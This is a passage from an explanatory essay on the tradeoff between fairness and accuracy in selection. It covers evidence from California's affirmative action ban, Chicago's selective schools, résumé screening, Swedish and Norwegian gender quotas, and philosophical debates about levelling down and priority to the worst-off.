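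| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation rate at the university | 60 of 100 (60%) | 48 of 70 (69%) |
| Graduates anywhere, of the same 100 people | 60 | 57 |

The university's graduation rate has risen by nine points, even though nobody is better off and three people have lost a degree. Researchers try to avoid mistaking such a rise for a real improvement by comparing students with the same preparation, but the 2014 study had only bands of scores and grades. When Bleemer used exact scores and grades instead, the apparent improvement disappeared.

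He also tested whether mismatch had been holding minority students back. After the ban, minority students in introductory science courses ranked about four percentiles higher in their classes by test scores, so if mismatch had been a problem, more of them should have gone on to the next course. The change was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 3.5 points, whereas the gap between minority and other students had been 11.2 points. Their grades did not improve either.

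This is better evidence of the ban's overall effect than the model of science degrees, because it uses a change that really happened and follows people wherever they went. It doesn't rule out mismatch, since a few badly prepared physics students could have been better off at Riverside without noticeably changing the average over all applicants.

### Other states, and the years since 2023

*The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education* (Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim, 2024) used census surveys to study Texas, California, Washington and Florida, the first four states to ban affirmative action. It compared people born in those states who were young enough for the ban to affect their applications with people who were too old, up to ten years either side of the cutoff.

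Hispanic women lost the most after the bans. Their chance of finishing college fell by 4 percentage points, their earnings by 8.1% and their employment by 3.6 percentage points. White women's earnings rose by 3.3%. Men of every group saw small effects at most. Some estimates suggest that Black men did better in the labour market, as the mismatch hypothesis would predict, but these estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Results also differed by state, and in Texas the estimated effect on Hispanic women's earnings was positive.

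The figures for Hispanic women look too large to come from admissions alone. They are averages over everyone born in the state, most of whom never applied to a selective university, yet the earnings loss is bigger than the 5% Bleemer found among people who did apply. Either the bans also affected Hispanic women in ways unrelated to admissions, or something else happened to the same generations in those states at about the same time. The study is more useful as a warning that California's results may not hold elsewhere, or for men and women alike.

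The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling extended the ban to private colleges and the whole country. The first students admitted entirely under it started in autumn 2024, and most will not finish a four-year degree before 2028, so nobody can yet measure its effect on degrees. A study of wages up to age 34, like Bleemer's, could not appear until about 2040.

The national effect could be larger than California's. After 1998, some of the strongest minority applicants whom Berkeley and UCLA turned down went to private universities, including the Ivy League, which could still consider race. Applicants today do not have that option. But when every college is under the same rule, fewer highly qualified minority students will be drawn away from the next tier of colleges, so those colleges could lose less than they would under a ban in one state.

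### Chicago replaces racial quotas with neighbourhoods

Chicago's public school system runs ten selective high schools, which admit pupils by an entrance score. It used racial quotas until 2009, then switched in 2010 to a system based on where applicants live. The new system sorts about 800 census tracts into four tiers, using six measures such as income, home ownership and adult education. Each school fills 30% of its places by score alone and divides the other 70% equally among the tiers.

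In the invented college example, the proxy doubled the loss. Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, estimated the effect of a real proxy, the tiers, on Payton and Northside, the two most selective schools. They used the 2013–14 application files, which include each pupil's ranking of schools, to rerun the assignment under different rules. The most informative comparison is with a rule that adds bonus points for being Black or Hispanic and for having a low income, with the bonuses set to produce the same mix of pupils as the tiers.

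| School and rule | Black or Hispanic | Low income | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payton, scores only | 21% | 15% | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| Payton, bonus points | 37% | 25% | 98.8 | 94.6 |
| Payton, neighbourhood tiers | 37% | 25% | 98.0 | 89.0 |
| Northside, scores only | 19% | 23% | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Northside, bonus points | 36% | 34% | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| Northside, neighbourhood tiers | 36% | 34% | 97.7 | 87.3 |

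The tiers lowered the average score at Payton by 1.1 points, when a loss of 0.3 points would have been enough. About three quarters of the loss at the two schools was avoidable.

Ellison and Pathak prefer to measure the spread of scores within a school, on the theory that a school teaches best when its pupils are at a similar level. Their efficiency measure is

(spread under bonus points − spread under scores only) / (spread under tiers − spread under scores only).

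The diversity achieved required only 28% of the widening in the spread that the tiers caused at Payton and 22% at Northside, so the tiers widened the spread about four times as much as necessary. The city could raise these shares to 44% and 39% by changing the weights on the neighbourhood measures and also using each pupil's own family income. Elaborate formulas built with machine learning did only slightly better, so most of the remaining loss seems to come from the ban on using race.

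The tiers also did badly at what they were designed for. A purely racial preference would have admitted more low-income pupils for the same spread of scores, even though the tiers use neighbourhood poverty directly. This is because a child from a poor neighbourhood who scores 97 out of 100 is unusual for that neighbourhood, and often is not poor. Race is also a less reliable guide to poverty among top scorers, but its reliability falls by less. Selectors can easily make this mistake if they choose a proxy because it works across the whole population, when what matters is how well it works among people near the cut-off.

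Under the tiers, the gap in average score between Black and Hispanic pupils and the rest was 3.2 points at Payton and 3.8 at Northside, compared with 1.8 at both under bonus points. The gap was wider because the tiers turned away high-scoring minority pupils from better-off areas. Supporters of race-neutral plans sometimes expect a narrower gap, because such plans also admit some white and Asian pupils with lower scores, but in Chicago that effect was too small to offset the loss of the high-scoring minority pupils.

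Explicit preferences were cheap at first and then became expensive, as the small-shift formula predicts. Holding the average at 98.8, Payton could have raised its Black and Hispanic share to 37%. Going above 50% would have lowered the average to 98.0. It was also cheap to pursue both goals at once:

| Bonus for race | Bonus for low income | Black or Hispanic | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points | None | 53% | 28% |
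| 2.6 points | 5 points | 48% | 40% |
| None | 6.9 points | 37% | 43% |

All three rules give Payton an average score of 98.0, the same as the tiers did. A selector who cares about both race and income would probably choose the rule in the middle row, since it comes close to the best result on both.

Pupils with the highest scores later did much better in college-level exams than those who scored 98. Over 40% of the highest scorers entered one of the most competitive colleges, compared with about 5% of pupils who scored between 85 and 90. But the highest scorers would have done well in any school, so these figures don't show that a school teaches worse when it admits pupils who scored 94.

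*Choice and Consequence*, by Angrist, Pathak and Zarate, estimates the effect of attending one of the selective schools by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-offs. Pupils who got in through the neighbourhood preferences gained nothing in reading and did worse in maths. Mismatch, in the sense of pupils being poorly prepared for the school, does not explain these effects, because they were similar at the more and less selective schools and among applicants unlikely to benefit from the preferences. If these schools do little for test scores, the city gives up less than the table suggests when it admits pupils with lower scores, and the pupils who get in also gain less. Ellison and Pathak measured losses in entrance scores for a single year's applicants.

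### An algorithm that interviews people it is unsure about

A selector that only picks people who resemble its past successes never learns how anyone else would perform. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) treats hiring as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others to learn more about them.

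Their algorithm screens résumés. It scores each applicant by how good that person could plausibly be, which gives an advantage to kinds of applicants the firm has seen little of. A simplified version uses this formula:

score = estimated chance of success + 2 × the standard error of the estimate.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 applicants with a common background and hired 100 of them, and has interviewed 20 with an unusual background and hired one. An ordinary algorithm compares 10% with 5% and stops interviewing people with the unusual background. The formula above gives the common background a score of about 12% and the unusual one nearly 15%, because a hiring rate based on only 20 interviews is very uncertain. The firm therefore interviews more people with the unusual background.

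If their true rate is 5%, their score falls below 12% after about 20 more interviews, by which point the firm has made roughly one fewer hire than it otherwise would have. If their true rate is 15%, the firm gets five more hires from every hundred such interviews for as long as it keeps recruiting. The formula does not include diversity, so the algorithm increases it only if minority applicants are among the people the firm knows least about.

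Li and colleagues tested their exploring algorithm on a Fortune 500 company's recruiting records for professional services jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, and the researchers compared the algorithm with two ordinary ones, one that never changed and one that updated after each round of 100 applicants. The exploring algorithm chose candidates who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the firm had interviewed. The ordinary algorithms also improved the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

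This is a gain for the employer on both counts, without a fairness rule. But the evidence comes from past records, and the firm never used the algorithm to choose anyone. It rejected about 95% of the 90,000 applicants at the résumé stage and interviewed only around 4,500, about one in ten of whom took a job. For the applicants it didn't interview, researchers have to infer from similar people how an interview would have gone. That is hardest for the unusual applicants whom the algorithm ranks highest.

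Success here means being hired, not doing the job well, as in the recruitment data that Nair and colleagues used. If interviewers underrate a group, the algorithm could therefore stop selecting candidates from it too early.

In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in the quality of different applicants over time, and the exploring algorithm learned about these changes better than the others did. An algorithm that has stopped interviewing a group gets no data showing that the group has improved. The advantage matters most to a large employer that hires steadily, because a firm that hires once a decade would run the experiment and never use the result.

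### Swedish party lists

In 1993 Sweden's Social Democratic Party adopted a zipper quota, which required its local branches to alternate men and women on the ballot. Opponents of quotas often predict that weaker candidates will replace stronger ones. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction with data on every politician in seven parties and 290 municipalities over ten elections, from 1982 to 2014. It measured competence by comparing each politician's earnings, taken from tax registers, with those of similar people.

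The quota changed some branches much more than others, because some already had nearly equal numbers of women and men on their lists. Besley and colleagues found that the men's competence rose most where the quota most increased the number of women. They argue that this happened largely because mediocre male leaders resigned.

A hypothetical party branch has ten seats, held by three women and seven men. The men score 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 for competence, an average of 55. A quota then limits men to five seats. If the two weakest men leave, the men's average rises to 60. But if the leader is the man who scores 45, he might use the quota to remove the two strongest men, his most dangerous rivals, and the average would fall to 50. A quota therefore doesn't automatically raise men's average competence, so the Swedish finding is evidence about which men left.

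The list as a whole improves only if the two new women are better than the two men they replace, which is a low standard when those men score 40 and 45. A constraint like this quota can therefore help the party while hurting its leaders, even if the leaders have none of the bias in judging candidates that the Rooney Rule is meant to correct. They may know who is good and still prefer weak colleagues, because strong ones threaten their position.

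The measure of competence is open to question because earnings reflect ambition and choice of career as well as ability, and a well-paid engineer may be a poor councillor. Comparing people with similar backgrounds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The branches with few women in 1993 may also have been old-fashioned in other ways and due for a change of leadership anyway. The study covers only who held office, so it doesn't show whether the municipalities were better run.

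### Norway's boards

In 2003, Norway passed a law requiring women to hold 40% of board seats at public limited companies, up from 9% at the time. Few companies complied voluntarily, so the government made the rule compulsory from January 2006. Companies had two years to comply or face dissolution.

In *The Changing of the Boards*, Ahern and Dittmar (2012) estimated the quota's effect on shareholders by comparing firms that had to change their boards by different amounts. A ten-person board with no women needed four, while one that already had three needed only one more. If the quota lowered firms' value, firms that needed more women should have lost more. They found a significant drop in share prices when the government announced the law, and over the following years a large decline in Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

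The theory of constraints predicts this result for a selector who already chooses well. An earlier version by Ahern and Dittmar adds that the sex of the new directors did not cause the loss. The new directors were younger and had less senior management experience, because firms had to recruit quickly from a group in which few people had the background they wanted.

Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, dispute the estimate on three grounds:

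- News about the quota came out gradually, so it is hard to say on which day investors learned of it.
- Norwegian shares tend to rise and fall together, which makes a chance movement look significant.
- The years after the law included the financial crisis, and firms with few women on their boards differed from the others in ways that could have affected how they came through it.

Because share prices move together, an average fall across many firms is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose 100 firms have share prices that typically move by 2% in a day. If the movements are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.2%, and an average fall of 1% is five standard errors from zero. If each pair of firms has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.9%, and the same fall is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. Comparing firms with more and fewer women removes shocks that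 affect both groups equally, but not a shock to one industry, such as a fall in the oil price, if firms with few women are concentrated in that industry.

*Does gender-balancing the board reduce firm value?*, another paper by Thorburn, Eckbo and Nygaard, examines the rise in women's share of board seats from 5% in 2001 to 40% in 2008. With corrected statistics, neither the share-price reactions nor the long-run stock and accounting figures showed an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. As with the four public programmes, that alone would be weak evidence that the change had no cost.

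Two other facts strengthen their case. Eckbo and colleagues report that boards' experience of running large firms did not decline, which suggests that there were plenty of qualified women. They also found that the quota did not cause firms to change to a private legal form, which would have been a fairly easy way to escape it. Shareholders facing large losses would have had good reason to push for the change.

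The two sides disagree mainly about how many suitable women there were. Both could be partly right about the directors, because new directors could be younger and less senior on average while boards kept the few members who had run large companies. The re-analysis is more convincing about the effect on company value, though a small loss remains possible. All of these estimates cover only effects on shareholders over a few years, and leave out any effect on the women who became directors or on the careers of women below them.

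### The cases compared

The last column gives the explanation that fits each result best. No study tested these conditions across cases.

| Change in the rules | Whose results, and when | Outcome | What seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ends racial preferences | Applicants, up to age 34 | Cost to Hispanic and some Black applicants, with little sign of a gain for others | Applicants whom the old rules kept out had good alternatives |
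| Chicago, bonus points for race and income (simulated) | Schools' entrance scores, one year | Small cost | Many strong applicants just below the cut-off |
| Chicago, neighbourhood tiers | Schools' entrance scores, one year | Cost about four times as large | The proxy works poorly among top scorers |
| Résumé screening that explores (simulated) | Employer's hiring rate, 40 months | Gain, with more diversity | The firm knew little about some kinds of applicants |
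| Swedish zipper quota | Competence of male politicians, 1982–2014 | Gain | Weak leaders had protected their own positions |
| Norwegian board quota | Shareholders, from the announcement to several years later | Large cost according to Ahern and Dittmar, none detectable according to Eckbo and colleagues | Depends on how many experienced women were available |

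## Whose utility should count, and is "trade-off" the right description?

Studies of Norway's board quota measured losses to shareholders, while studies of California's affirmative action ban measured applicants' wages. These findings can't establish whose gains and losses ought to matter. People also disagree about whether gains to others can always override a person's claim to fair treatment.

### Weighing the consequences directly

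Corbett-Davies and Goel take a consequentialist position, judging a policy by its results, and they think formal fairness criteria are poor guides to those results. In 2018 they recommended that a designer estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and treat equally risky people alike. They give the example of women accused of crimes, who are less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime later. A score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and encourages needlessly harsh decisions, so a rule against considering sex would harm them. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women.

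They also draw on the economist Gary Becker, who described discriminators as people who give up profit to avoid dealing with a group. If the bank with 500 applicants required a 0.95 chance of repayment from group A but only 0.85 from group B, it would refuse 20 profitable borrowers and lose 5 units. By Becker's standard, treating applicants fairly therefore increases the selector's utility.

But the bank's utility leaves out its borrowers. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) separates the selfish aim of a bank that maximises revenue from the fairness rule that a regulator may impose on it. A regulator could also count borrowers' welfare directly. Suppose it treats 50 points on a borrower's credit score as worth one unit of the bank's profit. In the earlier simulation, a loan changed a borrower's score by 225p − 150 points on average, so the combined value of a loan is

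(5p − 4) + (225p − 150)/50 = 9.5p − 7.

This is positive when p is above about 0.74. The best policy is still one cut-off for everybody, but it is lower than the bank's 0.8.

| Policy | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Bank's utility | Borrowers' total score change, compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30 | 280 | 162.5 | – |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 200 | 137.5 | −2,925 |
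| Counting borrowers' welfare | 50 | 320 | 147.5 | +1,125 |

Group A gets the same 50 loans under the last two policies. Parity costs the bank more, and group B's borrowers lose 3,300 points under it while group A's gain only 375. This is a good case for weighing consequences directly, although group B's lending rate is still 30 percentage points higher than group A's under the last policy.

The answer depends on the exchange rate of 50 points to one unit, which data cannot determine. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that any set of decisions is what a social planner would choose under some weighting of different people's welfare. A selector that refuses to choose a rate, or has never considered whose welfare matters, therefore still acts as if it had assigned such weights.

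### Claims that other people's gains do not cancel

Adding up gains and losses can justify treating a few people badly if enough others benefit. In his 1990 paper *Fairness*, the philosopher John Broome distinguished claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A patient has a claim to a treatment if somebody owes it to them, not merely because it would do good. In Broome's account, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

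Suppose a hospital has 10 doses for 20 patients who all have a claim to one. Ten patients would gain three years of life each, and the other ten would gain two. Treating the first ten gains the most, 30 years in total. If the strength of a claim matches the size of the gain, proportional treatment could mean a lottery that gives each of the first ten a 60% chance and each of the others a 40% chance. The expected gain is then 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 26 years. Broome defended lotteries on the grounds that a chance of a good partly satisfies a claim to it. He also thought that a large enough benefit could outweigh fairness, so he might still have let the hospital treat the first ten.

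A cut-off does not satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, because the person just above it gets everything and the person just below gets nothing. Using a different cut-off for each group does not change that.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a stricter idea, the side constraint, which limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal even when breaking it would do more good. For example, a sheriff may not frame an innocent person, even to stop a riot that would kill several others. A fairness constraint in an optimisation problem also restricts the selector, who maximises utility only among the policies that meet it, but it protects a group's average rather than each person. Equalized odds led the college described earlier to reject 28 strong applicants while admitting 8 much weaker ones from the same group, and it would be hard to tell those 28 that the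 college had respected their claims. Nozick would probably not have wanted fairness constraints for private lenders, because he thought owners were generally free to use their property as they chose.

The idea of a claim is most convincing in court. Among Broward County defendants with no later violent arrest, a single cut-off would have detained Black people more than twice as often as white people. A person who would not commit a violent crime has a strong claim not to be in jail, whatever the gain in public safety. But an absolute ban on detaining such people would end detention based on predictions, because no prediction is perfect. Anyone proposing a less absolute constraint has to specify whether the court owes each defendant the same standard of evidence as everyone else or the same chance of a mistaken detention.

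### Coins and people

The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2021, supports the first answer. Hedden imagines that everyone holds a coin with a label giving its true chance of landing heads, and that people sit in two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It never considers the room. It seems perfectly fair to everybody, but with simple numbers it produces these results:

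| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1 | 50 at 0.6 and 50 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads, among those that land heads | 90% | 60% |
| Predicted heads, among those that land tails | 10% | 40% |
| Landed heads, among those predicted to | 90% | 60% |

The predictor fails equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity, even though the rooms have the same base rate. It would also fail demographic parity if one room had more high-numbered coins than the other. Hedden concludes that these criteria cannot be requirements of fairness, since a fair predictor can violate them. The argument does not rule out calibration within groups, which the predictor satisfies because each label means the same thing in both rooms. Hedden does not conclude that every decision based on a calibrated score is fair. An institution may use the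 prediction unfairly, or the conditions that gave people their coins may be unfair.

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas an applicant's score comes from the records of similar people. Half of the applicants with a score of 0.5 will repay, and a lender with better information might be able to tell which half, while there is nothing more to learn about a coin. If the lender has poor data on group A, it makes more mistakes about that group's good borrowers because of a problem it could fix, and the coin example cannot show that this is fair.

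The reply limits Hedden's argument but does not successfully defend the criteria. Error rates can differ between groups even when the lender knows as much about one group as the other, and the natural remedy for poor data is better data. Predicting is also different from deciding. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that accuracy concerns what one ought to believe and fairness concerns what one ought to do. Even if a court's predictions are fair, it could still have obligations to defendants in how it uses them.

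### Equality, priority and the worst-off

People who agree that a gap between groups matters can still disagree about why. To see how, suppose the bank with 200 applicants can ignore the gap, close it by refusing 30 good borrowers in group B, or check bank statements. The checks would find 10 low scorers in group A who are as safe as the high scorers, but would use up money that would have funded 12 loans in group B.

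| Policy | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Parity by refusing good borrowers | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Checks | 40 | 48 | 88 | 8 |

Every borrower in the table has a 0.9 chance of repaying, so each loan does the same expected good.

- A utilitarian, who adds up benefits equally, prefers no constraint, with 90 loans.
- A strict egalitarian cares only about the gap and prefers parity.
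- A pluralist egalitarian cares about the gap and the total. If closing the gap by one loan is worth k loans, checks beat no constraint when k is above 0.09, and parity beats checks only when k is above 3.5.
- A Rawlsian maximises the position of the worse-off group and prefers checks, with 40 loans to group A. This rule alone is indifferent between no constraint and parity, since group A gets 30 loans either way.
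- A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and does not care about the gap itself. Checks bring 10 loans to group A and take 12 from group B, so they are better if a loan in group A counts for more than 1.2 times as much. Parity is never better than no constraint, because it benefits no one.

The Rawlsian and priority views fit awkwardly with group statistics. A prioritarian cares about badly off people, and some people the bank refuses in group B may be poorer than some of its new borrowers in group A. John Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which determine people's lifelong prospects, so applying it to one bank's loans goes beyond its intended use.

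### Levelling down

Parity in that table removes 30 loans from group B and adds none for group A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit used it to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, it would be in one way better if sighted people went blind, even though no blind person would see any better. The objection also applies to pluralist egalitarians, who would say that blinding people is much worse overall but must still accept that it is better in one way, which many people find absurd.

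Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to algorithms. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually, lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

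Fairness software takes both steps because it searches for the most accurate model that meets the fairness criterion, and changing the least certain decisions in each group reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed the gaps partly by worsening results for the better-off group. Developers can easily miss this because they usually report only the gap.

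Levelling down is a loss to the better-off group that does nothing to help the other group, and Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses of this kind. By contrast, if a clinic has a fixed number of scans, a scan that one group loses can go to the other.

Egalitarians have several replies. Larry Temkin rejected the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. For example, a world in which the cruel flourish and the kind suffer seems unjust, even if changing it would only make the cruel worse off. Christiano and Braynen, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, defend a principle of equality that itself favours states in which everyone is better off. Under that principle, an egalitarian has no reason to welcome 30 loans each when 60 each is possible, but its defenders still need a way to compare 30 each with 30 and 60.

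Levelling down can also lead to something better. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the courts ruled on the state's marriage law, so that it would not have to refuse only same-sex couples. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools in response to an order to desegregate them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Both governments took something away from everybody, but Benton County did it to support the couples' claim and Jackson did it to resist integration. A welfare total that counted only pools and licences would not include that difference.

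Another defence of parity is that it changes the lender's incentives. Without a constraint, finding one more good borrower in group A earns the bank 0.5 units. Under parity, the same discovery also lets the bank lend to a good borrower it was refusing in group B, so it earns 1 unit. Parity therefore doubles the reward for learning more about group A, and a bank that does so may end up making more loans in both groups. If it does not, the 30 people in group B have lost their loans with no benefit to either group.

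Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, by requiring a minimum rate for every group, so that the selector has no reason to lower any group's rate to close a gap. On census data, this raised the share of women with a favourable prediction without reducing the share of men, although reaching full parity this way reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. The proposal suits cancer screening, where the minimum would apply to the share of cancers found. It is riskier in lending, because a minimum selection rate helps people only when selection is good for them. If the bank had to lend to 40% of group A without any checks, the ten extra borrowers would each have a 0.5 chance of repaying and would lose 37.5 points on average.

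### When every group loses

Both groups and the bank can even end up worse off. If the bank must make exactly 90 loans and obey demographic parity, it lends to 45 people in each group. Group A's mean score change falls from 15.8 to 10.1 points because 15 of its new borrowers are bad risks. Group B's falls from 31.5 to 23.6, and the bank's profit falls from 45 to 15.

Hu and Chen found a similar result without assuming that selection can hurt people. They measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a favourable decision. Their selector uses a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between predicted successes and failures. The selector must keep the statistical link between group membership and distance from the boundary below a limit. They gradually tightened this limit and tracked what happened to each person.

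Over some ranges, tightening the fairness limit made the selector's results worse without changing any decisions. At certain points, it changed a decision. If someone went from accepted to refused and nobody moved the other way, one group lost, the other gained nothing and the selector was also worse off. In census data, the welfare of men and women rose and fell unevenly as the limit tightened, and some stricter settings were worse for both. Always preferring the "fairer" model therefore violates the Pareto principle, which favours an option that is better for everyone.

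Whether a fairness constraint can make both groups lose places depends on the method. A selector that imposes exact parity with separate cut-offs never lowers group A's selection rate, as the 2018 lending model showed, so the two groups cannot both lose places. Hu and Chen's selector, by contrast, adjusts one boundary and uses a simplified stand-in for the fairness criterion, as much practical software does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) likewise reports constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

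### Is the trade-off an artefact?

Some critics object to describing fairness and accuracy as competing goals at all. Cooper and Abrams argue that this description is a modelling choice that puts the burden of proof on fairness. Researchers write about the cost of fairness and almost never about the cost of accuracy.

Moving from the unconstrained policy to parity costs the bank with 500 applicants 25 units of profit. Moving from parity to the unconstrained policy earns it 25 units more, but 20 people in group A lose their loans while 80 in group B gain them. The choice of starting point changes what needs justifying, but the available policies stay the same.

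Cooper and Abrams also object to how accuracy is measured. If past lenders wrongly marked Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that matches those records counts as accurate even though it repeats the lenders' errors, and the "trade-off" is between fairness and past unfairness. They are wary of collecting more data as a remedy, because the extra scrutiny falls on groups that already face more surveillance. That objection applies to the checks in the earlier example, which only group A must undergo.

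Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, develops the point about measurement. An employer wants good employees but may train a model on similarity to past hires, because that is what the records contain. A court wants to know who will reoffend but has data on who was arrested. Cofone concludes that a real trade-off requires three conditions:

- The fairness criterion does not itself involve accuracy.
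- The recorded outcome closely tracks what the selector cares about.
- The recorded outcome is not biased.

The last condition is sound, as the case of the employer whose supervisors misrecorded good work showed. The others are weaker. Cofone counts equalized odds as involving accuracy because it compares error rates, but error rates can be equal without being low. The college that met equalized odds expected 96 graduates, compared with 103 without a constraint, even though it knew every applicant's chances exactly.

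Random errors in the records do not remove a trade-off either. If clerks record one outcome in ten wrongly, regardless of the person's group, a true difference of 10 percentage points in success rates appears as 8, so the records understate what the selector loses.

Cofone's argument also depends on evidence about the direction of the bias. He cites research that found police are more likely to arrest Black suspects, and argues that releasing more Black defendants than an arrest-based score recommends may correct for this. However, the records from 16 states described earlier showed higher arrest rates for white offenders in robbery and assault. Cofone accepts that a fairness adjustment can correct too much or too little.

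In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects that researchers study a single decision point and ignore the circumstances around it. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores reproduces the inequalities between the schools they attended. Green recommends reducing both the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm that an unfavorable decision causes.

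In the bank example, the first reform would be worth more than any constraint. If better schooling or jobs turned 30 of group A's low scorers into high scorers, the bank would lend to 60 people in each group and earn 60 units instead of 45. Parity would not reduce the bank's earnings, and nobody in group B would lose a loan. Under the second reform, a court could offer defendants at high risk of missing a hearing a ride to the courthouse instead of jailing them. These are better goals than an equal error rate, but the bank cannot reform the schools, and reform by others would come too late for today's applicants.

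Scarcity can also create a conflict between fairness and total benefit when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a hospital has ten kidneys and knows exactly how much each patient would gain from one. Ten patients in group B would each gain 10 years of life, and ten in group A would each gain 6, because worse medical care earlier in life damaged their health. Giving every kidney to group B yields 100 years, and giving five to each group yields 80. Past injustice explains why group A would gain less, and it may be a good reason to split the kidneys, but splitting them still means 20 fewer years of life in total. A prioritarian would prefer the split to giving every kidney to group B if a year for someone in group A counted for more than 1.67 times as much as a year for someone in group B.

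If all twenty patients would gain 10 years, an even split would not reduce the total years gained. Ten of them would still go without a kidney, and the hospital would have to justify its choice to them.
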